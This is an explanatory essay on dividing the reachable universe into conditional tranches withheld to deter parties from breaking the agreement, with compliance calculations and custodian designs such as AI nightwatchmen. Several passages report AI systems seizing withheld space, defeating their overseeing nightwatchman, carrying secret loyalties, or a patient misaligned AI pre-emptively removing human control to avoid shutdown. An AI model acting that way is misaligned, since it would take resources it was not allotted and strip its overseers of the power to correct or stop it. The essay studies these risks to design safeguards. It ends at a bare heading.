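# Withholding Part of the Universe to Keep Parties to a Division of Space

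## Dividing space when no one can enforce the division

The reachable universe is the part of space that a craft leaving Earth today could ever get to. It has an edge because the expansion of the universe is accelerating. Galaxies more than roughly 16 billion light-years away are receding too fast for even light sent now to reach them. The region within that distance contains something like 20 billion times as much ordinary matter as the Milky Way. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to claim territory beyond Earth, but lawyers still dispute who may keep material mined there, and the treaty created no court or police to settle the matter.

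Interest in dividing space has grown with the expectation that advanced AI will speed up science and industry enough to make large-scale settlement feasible much sooner than once assumed. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists space governance among the "grand challenges" of such a period. One reason to fix the shares early is that a temporary technological lead could become permanent material superiority, as *How to make the future better* warns. Earth catches less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so a country or company that captured the rest could multiply its energy supply about a billionfold. Another reason is the risk of waste in more distant space. *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that if settlers may keep whatever they can grab and defend, they have reason to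 burn resources on launching more and faster probes than their rivals, though how much they could physically waste is unclear. A division agreed before anyone has a decisive lead would remove much of the motive for racing, provided the parties kept to it.

States have already begun to take positions. In November 2026 President Trump proclaimed an American right to develop and settle the solar system under US law, as Dinner reported in *Trump declares 'American space superiority for all eternity' in election night proclamation* (2026).

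Spain and Portugal set a precedent for dividing territory before exploring it. *Carving up the future* recounts that within 15 months of Columbus's return from the Americas in March 1493, they had negotiated a treaty that split the non-Christian world along a line, with Spain taking the west and Portugal the east. They had no maps, and nobody had yet established that Columbus had found a new continent. The Treaty of Tordesillas gave each crown its whole share at once, so Portugal had no undelivered share to forfeit when its settlers in Brazil pushed far to the west of the line. They did so partly during the sixty years when one king ruled both countries, and in 1750 Spain signed a new treaty that recognised most of what they had taken.

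An authority strong enough to enforce the division would solve the problem, as states do within their own borders, but Forethought doubts that one could do so between galaxies. If an aggressor conquers an occupied galaxy, its neighbours may need millions of years to learn of the attack and prepare a response, and each would rather strengthen its own defences than fight a distant punitive war. The problem is somewhat less severe if space is defence dominant, meaning that holding territory takes far fewer resources than conquering it, because conquest would then seldom be worthwhile. But defence dominance also protects parties that break the agreement in other ways. For example, a settler could occupy empty star systems allotted to someone else and build defences that would take too many resources to overcome.

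If a division hands out all of space on the first day, no party expects anything more from the agreement after that, and each keeps what it holds whether it behaves well or badly. Forethought's remedy is to put an enforcing AI aboard every probe. Another is to withhold some of the space at first.

### Staged schedules already in print

The most prominent proposal for handing out space in stages comes from a scenario about AI policy. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) describes a future in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, until 2040. The scenario is a recommendation, not a forecast. The AI Futures Project, which produced it, put its ideas about space in an epilogue and a supplement called Space Governance Plan. According to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the group kept them out of the main text because it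 feared that policymakers in Washington would balk at a discussion of which type of auction to use for allocating galaxies. In the epilogue, everyone receives tickets to space resources and may sell them. A reader in the online discussion of *AI 2040* estimated one person's portion at about a ten-billionth of everything within reach.

According to a critic, the supplement also suggests a slower schedule that would distribute 10% of the resources now, 10% in a century, 10% in a millennium, and so on. If the wait keeps growing tenfold, the tenth and last portion would come in ten billion years, and a promise that distant may be worth little to anyone today.

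The same critic would hold back far more at the start. In this alternative, people would allocate only the resources within 1,000 light-years now and leave each further shell of the same thickness to "some future competition or civic process". A sphere of that radius contains on the order of ten million stars, and the reachable universe contains well over a billion trillion, so the first allocation would cover something like one part in a hundred trillion. Reaching the edge would take some 16 million shells. A reader objected that contestants could swamp the later rounds by copying themselves. The critic replied that copies might count as a single entity, and conceded that the process would need some adjustment to stop people from using what they already hold to win the next round.

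A reader commenting on *A nightwatchman on every probe* offers a third suggestion. Before anyone expands beyond the solar system, the reader would raise everyone's resources tenfold, evaluate what happens, and repeat. About seven more such steps would give people their share of a Dyson swarm, a cloud of collectors that gathers most of the Sun's output.

The critic wants to go slowly mainly for the sake of fairness. A single allocation of saleable claims, made in the decade when human-level AI arrives, would let whoever was rich at the time buy up everyone else's galaxies permanently. Such a settlement might not even last. Another writer, estimating what a galaxy would fetch on the market, supposes that if galaxies sold too cheaply, whoever held power a thousand years later would declare the auction unfair and reverse the trades. The critic also argues that people make mistakes, and that several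 rounds would let them repair a faulty procedure before the next round, which a one-time award would not allow. The reader who proposed tenfold steps similarly wants to learn how settlements go wrong before the distances between them become large.

Provisional terms can also make an agreement easier to join. The founders of Intelsat, the US-led venture that built the first global communications satellite network, started under interim agreements. They opened talks on definitive agreements after five years, and those took effect four years later. *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* says that making the first terms temporary helped bring in countries other than the United States.

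These are good reasons, but none of them is about gaining leverage over what parties do after the division. As described, all three schedules would deliver the later portions regardless of how the recipients had behaved in the meantime. The next 10% is released once enough time has passed. A party that broke its word in one shell could still compete for the next. The reader's proposed evaluations between tenfold steps might reveal misconduct, but their stated purpose is to learn, and the comment proposes no penalty for misconduct.

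The AI Futures Project does address how people behave before the division. According to the critic, the project worries in its supplement that people who expect a division by bargaining power will spend the years of rapid AI progress competing for position instead of cooperating to reduce risk, and the epilogue includes a plan to give 10% of resources to people who have behaved altruistically. The critic thinks people would find this reward easy to game. It is also limited as a way to enforce a division, because once the recipients have the resources, the givers have no further leverage over them.

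### Making later portions conditional

The proposal adds the missing condition that later portions go only to parties that have kept their commitments. A party is any state, company, group or AI system that has bound itself to the division and can receive shares under it. The remainder is the part of the reachable universe that the parties have agreed to hold in common and have not yet allocated. A tranche is a portion of the remainder released at one time. The custodian is whoever or whatever physically stops the parties from taking any of the remainder before it is released. It might be an institution, a set of machines, or merely an arrangement under which the parties watch one another.

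A breach is an act that violates the agreed division or its conditions, such as seizing a neighbour's star or sending probes into the remainder before its release. If the terms include rules of conduct, like the bans on slavery and torture in *AI 2040*, a party can also commit a breach within its own territory.

The aim is a self-enforcing agreement, one that each party keeps without an outside enforcer because it benefits from doing so. The American economist Thomas Schelling gave an early account of how this can work in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Schelling observed that many agreements hold only because a party that cheats today would lose future agreements worth more to it than the immediate gain. Parties who expect no future dealings can create some by dividing one large exchange into a series of small ones. Schelling imagines two parties who would each give a million dollars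 to the Red Cross on condition that the other does. Whoever pays first risks the full million, and because both can see this, the agreement may never start. If they pay in small consecutive instalments instead, each can test the other's good faith and stop after losing one instalment if the other cheats.

Withholding part of the universe applies the same reasoning, but it requires a custodian, which Schelling's donors do not need. In Schelling's example, the donor keeps the unpaid money in the donor's own account and can stop simply by not paying. The parties to a division of space can reach the remainder, so one that has lost its claim to the next tranche may try to take it.

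Whether the prospect of exclusion suffices depends on four quantities. Let G be what a party gains from a breach. Let V be the present value of its future tranches if it complies, meaning what those later deliveries are worth to it today, and let W be the present value of what it would still get of them after a breach that the others detect and answer. Let q be the chance that they do detect and answer it. A party that complies can look forward to V. A party that commits a breach takes G; with probability q it then falls back to W, and with probability 1 − q nobody responds and it collects V all the same. Breach is therefore worth G + qW + (1 − q)V. Compliance is worth at least as much when V is no smaller than that sum, which simplifies to

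G ≤ q(V − W).

Under this compliance condition, a party complies when its gain from breach is at most the chance of detection and response multiplied by the future value it would lose. The derivation assumes that the party maximizes expected value and keeps its earlier tranches whether or not it complies. The second assumption is deliberately pessimistic, since the deterrent would be stronger if the others could also take back what they had already handed over. Under defence dominance, though, they may well be unable to.

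Suppose a party's future tranches are worth 100 units to it today. The others would catch and answer a breach half the time, and the party could then still obtain 20 units, perhaps by raiding the remainder. The right-hand side is 0.5 × (100 − 20), or 40, so a breach is worth committing only if it brings in more than 40 units.

The condition also shows why simpler schemes fail. If the parties hand out everything on the first day, there are no future tranches, so V and W are both zero and any positive gain makes a breach worthwhile. An unconditional schedule does no better. A party on the 10% timetable may still have an immense amount to come, but if it will receive those portions whatever it does, W equals V and the right-hand side is again zero. Delay gives the other parties leverage only if release depends on conduct, and only to the extent that they can carry out the exclusion.

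That last qualification is open to a broader scepticism about cosmic property. *On owning galaxies* argues that property rights always rest on violence and power, and that it would be very strange if human ones survived the arrival of superintelligence. The compliance condition does not depend on anyone respecting property rights, so it avoids the objection as stated, but the point about power still applies. For a party strong enough to take the remainder at any time, W is close to V, and the others have nothing to threaten it with. The scheme therefore requires either parties of roughly comparable strength or a custodian that none of them can overpower.

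## Checking that the withheld share outweighs the gain from cheating

Even though the remainder would be vast, V, the present value of a party's future tranches, may be less than the party could gain by cheating. V measures what those tranches are worth to that party on the day it is tempted to cheat. It can be small if the party must wait a long time for them, has little use for more than it already holds, or doubts that they will arrive.

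### How waiting weakens the incentive

Most people value a benefit less the later they expect to receive it, and economists describe this with a discount rate. At 1% a year, a benefit due in t years is worth 1/1.01^t of what it would be worth today. The table assumes a party is due a fixed fraction of every tranche on the 10% timetable suggested for *AI 2040*, and shows the value of its later tranches today as a percentage of everything it is due. It ignores the galaxies that cosmic expansion would carry out of reach in the meantime.

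| Tranche due in | At 1% a year | At 0.1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 3.7% | 9.0% |
| 1,000 years | 0.0005% | 3.7% |
| 10,000 years | practically nothing | 0.0005% |
| All later tranches together | 3.7% | 12.7% |

The party is still due 90% of its share. Discounted at 1% a year, that 90% is worth no more to it than 3.7% delivered today, so a breach would be worthwhile for any larger gain, even if the others were certain to notice and could exclude the party completely. Almost all of the 3.7% comes from a single tranche, so the other eight have practically no effect on the party's behaviour.

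V also drops whenever a tranche arrives. The day before the century tranche is due, that tranche is worth nearly its full 10%. The day after, the next tranche is 900 years away and is worth about 0.0013% if discounted at 1% a year, or 4.1% if discounted at 0.1%. Anyone judging a schedule therefore has to check the condition just after each release, when the party has least to lose.

A party's discount rate reflects both its impatience and the chance that it will not be there to collect. A government that faces an election every four years, with even odds each time, has about one chance in 34 million of still being in office after a century. If its leaders cared only about what arrived during their own time in power, they would ignore the century tranche. States often plan further ahead, but the leaders in office at the time may be the ones who decide whether to cheat. A person who no longer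 aged would lose one large reason to discount the distant future, but might still be impatient. An AI system with good backups could expect to last indefinitely, and its patience would depend largely on how its developers had trained it.

*EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2025) measured the patience of 16 language models by having them choose between $100 now and a larger sum one month to five years later. The researchers then calculated the annual interest rate that best matched each model's choices. All but one model chose fairly consistently, and newer models tended to be more consistent. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models discount the future three to eight times less steeply than people do.

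But the same researchers found this patience unstable. They asked models to choose between two investments, only one of which could meet a set deadline. The small model they studied most closely picked the one that missed the deadline about half the time, and only leading commercial models chose correctly in at least 95% of cases. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) likewise found that most models' choices did not fit standard discounting, in which a bigger reward makes waiting more attractive and a longer delay makes it less so. Its results may differ from those of Fish and colleagues partly because it included small models such as Qwen3-4B.

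It is also unclear whether such tests measure how an AI system would treat resources of its own. Fish and colleagues asked the models to choose on behalf of a user. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) reproduces an exchange in which a model replied that it had no preferences or sense of time and had simply estimated a discount rate common among people. Fish and Rios-Sialer used delays of at most ten years, a tenth of the wait for the first withheld tranche.

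People also complicate the check because they do not seem to discount at a constant rate. Psychologists often use a hyperbolic formula, in which a reward A due in t years is worth A/(1 + kt) today. The value falls steeply at first and then levels off, so a person can sincerely prefer compliance when signing and change their mind later. Suppose k is 0.1, and in 200 years a party will have a chance to seize 30 units but would then lose a 100-unit tranche due a century after that. Today the seizure is worth 1.4 units and the tranche 3.2, so the party intends to comply. When the chance arrives, the seizure is worth 30 and the tranche only 9. An estimate of V made at the signing would not account for this reversal.

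Greater patience usually strengthens the incentive to comply, but it can also raise G. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models an AI that has goals its developers did not intend and faces a continuing risk that people will shut it down. If the AI is patient enough, it has a strong incentive to remove their control pre-emptively. In a division of space, a patient party that feared unfair exclusion might also greatly value a breach that freed it from the custodian, because it would care about the many years of freedom that followed.

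Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that differences in patience also give parties a reason to trade. An impatient government could sell its century tranche to a patient AI system in return for a smaller holding today. Both would be better off, but the government would then have no withheld share left to lose, so its V would be zero. The terms would have to forbid such sales or make delivery to the buyer depend on the seller's conduct. Tentative bids could still be useful to the designer, since the price at which a party would sell is probably a better guide to its discount rate than anything it says about its patience.

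### How much a party values having more

Even a perfectly patient party may not value the universe in proportion to its size. Under logarithmic utility, a common model of diminishing returns, every doubling of a holding adds the same value. In an example from *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, going from $100,000 to $200,000 counts for as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. Likewise, a second planet is worth as much to someone with one planet as a thousand more galaxies are to someone with a thousand.

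Suppose a party values its holdings by the logarithm of the number of stars it has. It starts with one star and receives 10^20 in its first tranche, which raises the value of its holdings by ln(10^20), or about 46. Nine more tranches of the same size multiply its holdings by ten, which adds ln(10), or about 2.3. Withholding those nine tranches therefore withholds 90% of the stars but only about 5% of the value.

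If returns diminish faster than this, utility can never exceed some ceiling, however many galaxies a party holds. One participant in an online discussion guessed that a very good society confined to the solar system would already be more than halfway to such a ceiling. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) shows that even an enormous prize can then matter little. It measures how quickly returns diminish with a parameter that equals 1 for logarithmic utility. At 1.5, a planner acting for the whole of society would accept at most about a 0.0028% risk of immediate extinction from misaligned AI in exchange for very rapid growth.

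The withheld share therefore gives a nearly satisfied party only a weak reason to comply, but how much this matters depends on what the party wants from a breach. If it wants something other than resources, such as freedom to run its territory in a way the terms forbid, diminishing returns reduce V but not G. If it wants more resources, they reduce both. For example, a party that has received one of ten equal tranches and could seize the equivalent of another from a neighbour ends up with 10 units if it complies, 11 if it cheats and nobody responds, and 2 if the others cut it off. Ignoring delay, a party that values resources linearly will comply if the chance of detection and response is at least one in nine, or 11%. For a party with logarithmic utility, about 6% is enough, because it would lose far more utility by falling from 11 units to 2 than it would gain by rising from 10 to 11.

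The same caution makes such parties reluctant to fight for everything. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes two rival powers, each with an even chance of ending up with 10,000 units or with 1. If a power has logarithmic utility, that gamble is worth only as much to it as a guaranteed 100 units, whereas an even split would give it 5,000. *How to make the future better* calls a certain 80% of a very large pie much more desirable than an 80% chance of the whole. A party with linear utility would be indifferent between the two.

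Cautious parties may still steal small amounts, though. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) warns that an extremely risk-averse AI might prefer stealing $10 with a 99% chance of success to cooperating for a 51% chance of $394. A custodian dealing with such parties may have more to fear from small breaches that are hard to notice than from attempts at conquest.

Some parties might never be satisfied. The critic who proposed releasing space in shells of 1,000 light-years argues that luxuries bring diminishing returns but a longer lifespan need not. A thousand galaxies contain roughly a thousand times as much usable energy as one, so they could keep a mind running roughly a thousand times as long. The amount of computation a party can perform grows in much the same way, but the benefit may grow more slowly. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi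 Paradox* (2024) cites findings that research yields roughly logarithmic returns, so a party that wanted computing power to make discoveries might be satisfied long before one that wanted it to live longer.

Forethought expects that self-interested desires will generally level off faster than altruistic ones, but it describes several that might not. Someone might value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, want as many blissful copies of themselves as possible, or collect galaxies for their own sake. Ideological aims, such as spreading a particular way of life, can be just as open-ended.

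These desires may matter more once a party is very wealthy. Suppose a party's utility is ln(x) + bx, where x is its holding and b is a small positive constant. One more unit is worth about 1/x + b. As the holding grows, the first term shrinks towards zero and the second stays the same, so a party could seem satisfied after its first tranche and still value every later one. Evidence from today's rich gives this idea mixed support at best. Forethought estimates that billionaires' philanthropy amounts to only about 6% of what their wealth would earn at a 5% real return, which suggests that extreme wealth alone does not make people pursue altruistic aims.

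A party might also care mainly about keeping up with a rival. It would gain nothing when everyone received an equal new tranche, but it would fall further behind with every release that excluded it. Its V would be roughly zero and its W negative, so the threat of exclusion could still be powerful.

A party with very modest aims presents the opposite problem. *notes on cooperating with unaligned ais* considers AI systems that would be satisfied with a millionth of the universe or less. It suggests that if they helped humans, they would probably get this much without any formal promise, because at least a few powerful people would want to repay them. If such a party could find a willing donor even after a breach, its W would be close to V, and the threat of exclusion would do little to deter it.

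### Whether the party expects delivery

Doubt about delivery reduces V directly. If a party believes with probability p that it will receive the promised tranches, they are worth pV to it, and the compliance condition becomes

G ≤ q(pV − W).

If the party thinks a promise has an even chance of being kept (p = 0.5), the promise counts for half as much. But the deterrent can shrink by more than half, because doubt lowers the reward for compliance without lowering what the party could take for itself. In the earlier example, where V was 100 units, W was 20 and q was 0.5, the limit on G was 40. With p at 0.5, the limit falls to 0.5 × (50 − 20), or 15. If p is below 0.2, the party expects to do better excluded than included.

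When a party has separate reasons to doubt an offer, the discounts multiply. *notes on cooperating with unaligned ais* imagines humans sincerely offering an AI half of all future resources if it does not try to take over. If humans had only an even chance of keeping their word, and the AI halved its estimate again because it could not trust its evidence, the offer would be worth 12.5% of all future resources. That could deter an AI with linear utility from an attempt with a 10% chance of success, but not from one with a 15% chance.

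Promising more doesn't reliably solve the problem. An AI with linear utility and an even chance of taking over the universe would want more than half of it in return for cooperating, and Forethought thinks the AI might not believe such an offer. Smaller promises are more credible because everyone can see that keeping them means giving up little. A designer who makes the later tranches larger may therefore raise V but lower p.

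Over long periods, doubt that the arrangement will last works much like a discount rate. If the arrangement has a 1% chance of collapsing each year, even a perfectly patient party has only a 37% chance of receiving the century tranche and about one chance in 23,000 of receiving the millennium tranche, so it would behave almost like a party with a 1% discount rate. Anyone who agrees with *On owning galaxies* that human property rights will not survive superintelligence would put the risk far higher. An AI system's ability to wait a million years therefore gives a designer little extra leverage unless the system also expects the agreement to last that long.

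### Finding the party with the weakest incentive

To check a proposed division, an assessor first lists everyone who could commit a breach, including factions and AI systems that could act without the rest of their side. For each of them, the assessor estimates G for their most profitable breach. The assessor then takes the value that party would place on the remaining tranches just after a release, multiplies it by p, subtracts W, and multiplies the result by q. Dividing this by G gives a ratio that can be compared across parties whose utilities are on different scales. A party with a ratio below 1 gains by cheating, and the party with the lowest ratio has the weakest incentive to comply.

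The figures below are invented for illustration. They apply to the 10% timetable just after the first release and assume linear utility and a q of 0.5 throughout. One tranche delivered today counts as 100 units.

| Party | Discount rate | V | p | W | q(pV − W) | G | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elected government | 5% | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.34 | 0.2 | 1.7 |
| Person who does not age | 1% | 37 | 0.8 | 0 | 14.8 | 5 | 3.0 |
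| AI system | 0.1% | 127 | 0.25 | 20 | 5.9 | 10 | 0.6 |

The AI system is the most patient of the three and has by far the highest V, but it is the only one that would gain by cheating, because it doubts the promise and could seize much of the remainder. Raising its confidence from 25% to 50% would lift its ratio to about 2.2. Doubling every later tranche would lift the ratio only to about 1.2 if the AI could then also seize twice as much, and to less if it found the larger promise harder to believe.

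The government passes this check only because it has little to gain from cheating, and a breach worth 0.4 units would be enough to tempt it. An earlier tranche would deter it more than a larger one. Discounted at 5% a year, a tranche due in ten years would be worth 61 units to it, compared with 0.8 for the same tranche due in a century.

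## Holding the remainder without a central authority

The AI system in the last table would gain by cheating partly because it could seize some of the remainder. If a custodian could keep the system out of the remainder completely, the system's W would fall from 20 to zero and its ratio would rise from 0.6 to about 1.6. Doubling every later tranche would raise the ratio less, so a designer may do better to guard the remainder well than to enlarge it.

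The custodian also has to let the other parties in after a breach. If the only possible response were to close the remainder to everyone, parties that had kept their commitments would lose their own tranches by responding and would be tempted to overlook the breach. A party thinking of cheating can anticipate this, which lowers q.

### Joint control of launches

At first, every probe must start near the Sun. The parties could put all powerful launchers under joint control and refuse to launch anything for any party that breaks the agreement. The others could keep launching, so only the violator would be penalized.

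Present law provides a small part of what joint control would require. Haqq-Misra (2023), in *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty*, explains that the Outer Space Treaty obliges states to authorise and supervise their companies' activities in space. The treaty also lets states inspect one another's installations there after reasonable notice, though the conditions for doing so remain unclear. Under joint control, each state would also have to give foreigners a say over its own launches. Sandler (2025), in *Governing Outer Space*, concludes that no spacefaring nation would accept supranational supervision of its space activities. The prospect of a share in the remainder might persuade some states, but a state that expected to win a race would still have reason to refuse.

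A party that wanted to evade the controls would build its own launcher, and the others would be more likely to notice if it needed a great deal of energy. *Space races* (Sandberg, 2018) gives formulas for estimating this energy. A 30-gram payload travelling at 87% of the speed of light, with an ideal rocket to slow it down at its destination, would have a launch mass of about 110 grams. Accelerating it would take roughly as much energy as the world's power stations now produce in an hour. If the party had to use a fusion rocket instead, the launch mass would rise to about two tonnes and the energy to about a year and a half of world electricity production.

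Either launch would be hard to hide today. But a party that had captured a millionth of the Sun's output would collect enough energy for the heavier one in half a second, and the others might be unable to tell the launch from ordinary industry. Inspectors would therefore have to examine the cargo as well as the power supply. Forethought notes that very slow probes, and probes that cannot build copies of themselves, pose no threat, but nobody yet knows at what point a probe becomes dangerous.

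Launch control also weakens with the first release outside the solar system, because a party with its own star can build launchers there. The 1,000-light-year shells proposed in *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* would give the first recipients the territory closest to the next shell. Joint control suits a schedule like the reader's tenfold steps much better, because the same inspectors could reach all the early tranches.

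### A veto for each party

The parties could instead require unanimous consent to release any tranche of the remainder. This would reassure a weak party that the others could not divide everything among themselves. However, a violator could veto any release that excluded it, and the others could then respond only by halting every release. A party content with its existing territory would lose little from the halt and could demand concessions for ending it.

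A reader of *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, an essay by an AI alignment researcher, argues that the problem with bargaining in a world where war is impossible is what happens when the parties fail to agree. On Earth, existing property rights could serve as the fallback, but unclaimed space has no obvious equivalent. If every party has a veto, the fallback is that nobody gets any more, which favours whoever least wants more.

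One remedy is to ignore the accused party's vote, but two violators can still protect each other. The European Union can suspend a member's voting rights for breaching its values only if all the other members first agree that a serious breach exists, and Hungary's government promised to block any such move against Poland. A three-quarters majority would be harder to obstruct. If one of ten parties were accused, three of the other nine would have to side with it to prevent its exclusion.

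As exclusion gets easier, though, a party has more reason to fear a false accusation. A coalition might invent a breach to share out the victim's tranches, and a party that expects this will have a lower p. The terms could reduce the temptation by leaving forfeited tranches unallocated. Even with a good voting rule, the parties would need a physical means of stopping a probe.

### A neutral AI custodian

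*A night-watchman ASI* proposes that leading powers jointly build an artificial superintelligence (ASI) with the narrow task of keeping the peace. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's term for a minimal state that does little beyond protecting people from violence and theft. Among other duties, the AI would stop premature claims to space. The essay describes a hypothetical treaty in 1700 in which England gives the other powers Canada in exchange for the whole Milky Way outside Earth. It argues that people today would reject that treaty because its signatories did not speak for later generations and had no idea what they were trading away.

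The essay does not work out how the AI should "unlock" space over time, but releasing it in conditional tranches could be one way. The AI could turn back one party's probes while letting the others pass. But no party could overrule it, so if its builders had given it a secret loyalty, the other parties would have no remedy. The essay therefore proposes that the major powers first agree on a written specification, then verify that the AI's training followed it and left no back door.

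If the United States and China could not trust a single system, each might build its own. The Chinese system would oversee the United States and its allies, and the American system would oversee everyone else. The essay leaves open how the two systems would settle a disagreement. If neither could overrule the other, each government would in effect have a veto again.

Some readers doubted that even a well-built custodian would be neutral. One pointed to experiments in which training a model on a narrow task changed its values much more broadly, and inferred that a peacekeeping AI would probably acquire political leanings too. Another observed that powerful states have rarely deferred to impartial judges, although impartial people can be found. The parties might defer more readily over territory that nobody holds yet, but a party strong enough to take it would be giving up a real opportunity.

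### A nightwatchman aboard every probe

Forethought's August 2026 proposal would spread the custodian across space. Every probe leaving the solar system would carry an ASI "nightwatchman". On arrival, the nightwatchman would keep a decisive military advantage over the colony and monitor its industry and any new superintelligence it built. It would let no further probe leave without a copy of itself aboard, and would stop probes that broke rules against wasteful racing.

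The nightwatchman would enforce a short universal code that protected property and forbade destroying the universe or creating astronomical amounts of suffering. It might also collect taxes, and settlers in different star systems could ask it to enforce contracts between them. Legitimate authorities could send it new rules, but cosmic expansion would eventually put distant colonies beyond the reach of any message.

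Forethought acknowledges several drawbacks. A code that was too broad or too hard to change could end moral progress, while a minimal or easily changed one would give rogue settlers ways around it. Identical nightwatchmen might all share the same bug. Using different designs would avoid that but make it more likely that at least one was flawed. The surveillance might have to cover every large industrial site, which some people would consider incompatible with freedom or privacy. Forethought says it would probably oppose its own proposal without strong guarantees that the nightwatchmen would enforce only the narrow code.

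It also calls for the expected number of failures, across all colonies and the whole future, to be far below one. Sandberg estimates that the reachable universe has about 10^22 stars. With one nightwatchman per star, each nightwatchman's lifetime chance of failure would have to be well below one in 10^22.

A scheme of withheld tranches seems to have a problem whether or not the nightwatchmen work. If they reliably prevent every breach, parties have nothing to gain from trying, so withholding the remainder adds little. But a party that can defeat its nightwatchman may also be able to seize the remainder, which brings W close to V.

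Between these extremes, though, the remainder can help. Suppose a nightwatchman blocks any given attempt with probability r, whether the party is attacking a neighbour or raiding the remainder. A successful attack is worth 60 units. The party's future tranches are worth 100, it could seize as much from an unguarded remainder, and the others detect and answer half of all attempts, including failed ones. The compliance condition becomes

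60(1 − r) ≤ 0.5 × [100 − 100(1 − r)].

This holds when r is at least about 55%. If the party had no remainder to lose and faced no other penalty for failure, an attempt would be worth making at any r below 100%. Together, a mediocre nightwatchman and a withheld share could therefore deter a party that neither would deter alone.

The calculation assumes that the party does not know whether it will succeed. A party that had found a reliable way to disable its nightwatchman could break the rules and then use the same method to enter the remainder. Using guards of a different design in the remainder would make this harder.

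Withheld tranches would be most useful against breaches that the nightwatchmen deliberately ignore. For example, Forethought would accept surveillance lax enough for a few people to avoid their galactic taxes. The nightwatchmen could keep everyone out of the remainder while the parties used it to enforce these lesser obligations. The nightwatchmen would then keep W low, and V would give the party an incentive to pay.

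### Deterrence and pursuit

Parties that could not agree on a custodian might watch one another and threaten to respond if anyone entered the remainder. The threat might not be credible, because each party would prefer to leave the burden of responding to others. A party that entered could also make itself hard to remove once there. Sandberg assumes that nobody can profitably take settled territory, because a technologically mature owner could destroy the resources there instead of surrendering them.

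The other parties could threaten in advance to destroy any star that a violator tried to claim. But carrying out the threat would destroy part of their own future tranches, and the violator could make the same threat once it arrived.

The compliant parties might do better to reach the remainder before a violator does. Sandberg finds that among technologically mature groups that start from the same place at the same time, the group with the most resources wins, provided it knows what the others are doing. It can send probes of the same mass to the same targets at higher speed. Several compliant parties acting together would usually have more resources than one violator.

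They would not have to launch at the same moment as the violator, either. If a violator travels at speed v₁ to a target at distance L, a pursuer travelling at a higher speed v₂ can leave up to L/v₁ − L/v₂ later and still arrive first. The table assumes that the violator travels at 80% of the speed of light and the pursuer at 81%, and ignores cosmic expansion.

| Distance to target | Violator's travel time | Head start a pursuer can overcome |
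|---|---|---|
| 10 light-years | 12.5 years | 8 weeks |
| 1,000 light-years | 1,250 years | 15 years |
| 100,000 light-years | 125,000 years | 1,500 years |
| 2.5 million light-years | 3.1 million years | 39,000 years |

Nearby stars are therefore by far the hardest to protect by pursuit. The other parties have a long time to notice and respond to a launch toward the distant parts of the remainder, which contain nearly all of its value.

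A slower group can also overtake a faster one by gathering fuel on the way. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80% of the solar system's resources travels 200 light-years at 83% of the speed of light and arrives after 240 years. Its rival can reach only 55% and would take 361 years to go directly. If the rival first settles nearby space and then uses everything it has gathered there for one dash, it arrives in 214 years. It loses if it gathers for less than 7 years or more than 40. Compliant parties could use this method to make up for a late start, but a weak violator that secretly took a few nearby stars could also use it against them.

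Collisions with dust and gas become more destructive as a probe speeds up, which limits how fast pursuers can travel. Once a violator is travelling as fast as any probe can survive, nobody can overtake it. Sandberg therefore suggests that a weaker group may want to launch early and secretly. Pursuers who succeed will also occupy part of the remainder before its release, so someone has to make them give it back.

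### Defence dominance favours whoever arrives first

In *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (2025), the researcher Beren Millidge gives a detailed physical argument that space is defence dominant, but cautions that it is not written by a physicist. Millidge imagines a war between the Milky Way and Andromeda, which are 2.5 million light-years apart and each controlled by a single civilisation that has reached the limits of known physics.

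Lasers powered by a whole galaxy's stars could vaporise a planet in a fraction of a second and would arrive without warning. But the attacker would have to aim them using light that left the target five million years before the beam landed, so they would hit stars and planets, which follow predictable orbits, and miss habitats that kept changing course at random. Projectiles could steer towards those habitats, but at 90% of the speed of light they would arrive more than 250,000 years after the light from their launch, and the defender could deflect them with far less energy than it took to launch them. Invasion ships would have to carry fuel for slowing down, and their braking would make them visible for thousands of years.

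The argument applies to evenly matched civilisations whose defenders have dispersed and prepared. Millidge excludes espionage and diplomacy, and allows that an attacker might fight at a loss out of hatred. A young civilisation still clustered around its stars would be vulnerable to a first strike. Between neighbouring stars the defender has only a small advantage, because the attacker's information is years or centuries old rather than millions of years old. The earliest tranches would probably lie close together, so they would benefit least from the defender's advantage.

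Defence dominance lowers G in the compliance condition, because a party has less to gain from attacking its neighbours' released territory. But it also raises W, because a violator that settles in the remainder can expect to keep what it takes. Millidge expects most galaxies to be controlled by whichever group settled them first, perhaps after a short war if two groups arrived at about the same time.

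The others would have some time to act while the new settlement was still weak. Sandberg cites an estimate that settlers would take about 40 years to put a new system's resources to use. If the others watch from near the Sun and respond with a laser, light from the landing must first reach them and the beam must then travel back, so they could strike within 40 years only at stars less than 20 light-years away. There are roughly a hundred such stars. They could keep firing at more distant settlements, but would probably miss any that had dispersed by then.

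Defence dominance would help the custodian if the custodian reached the remainder first. The parties could jointly send guards to each part of the remainder before allowing any settlers to leave, so that a violator would have to attack a prepared defender. The energy required need not be prohibitive. By Sandberg's figures, sending a one-kilogram probe to every star in the reachable universe at 96% of the speed of light would use up matter equal to about half the Moon's mass, if the builders could convert matter into energy perfectly.

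Trust would be the greater obstacle. The guards would have to build their own defences after landing and decide whom to admit using outdated information. They would also have to remain stronger than the recipients of earlier tranches. Parties that would not trust one AI custodian near the Sun would have even less reason to trust vast numbers they could never inspect.

### Property without a sovereign

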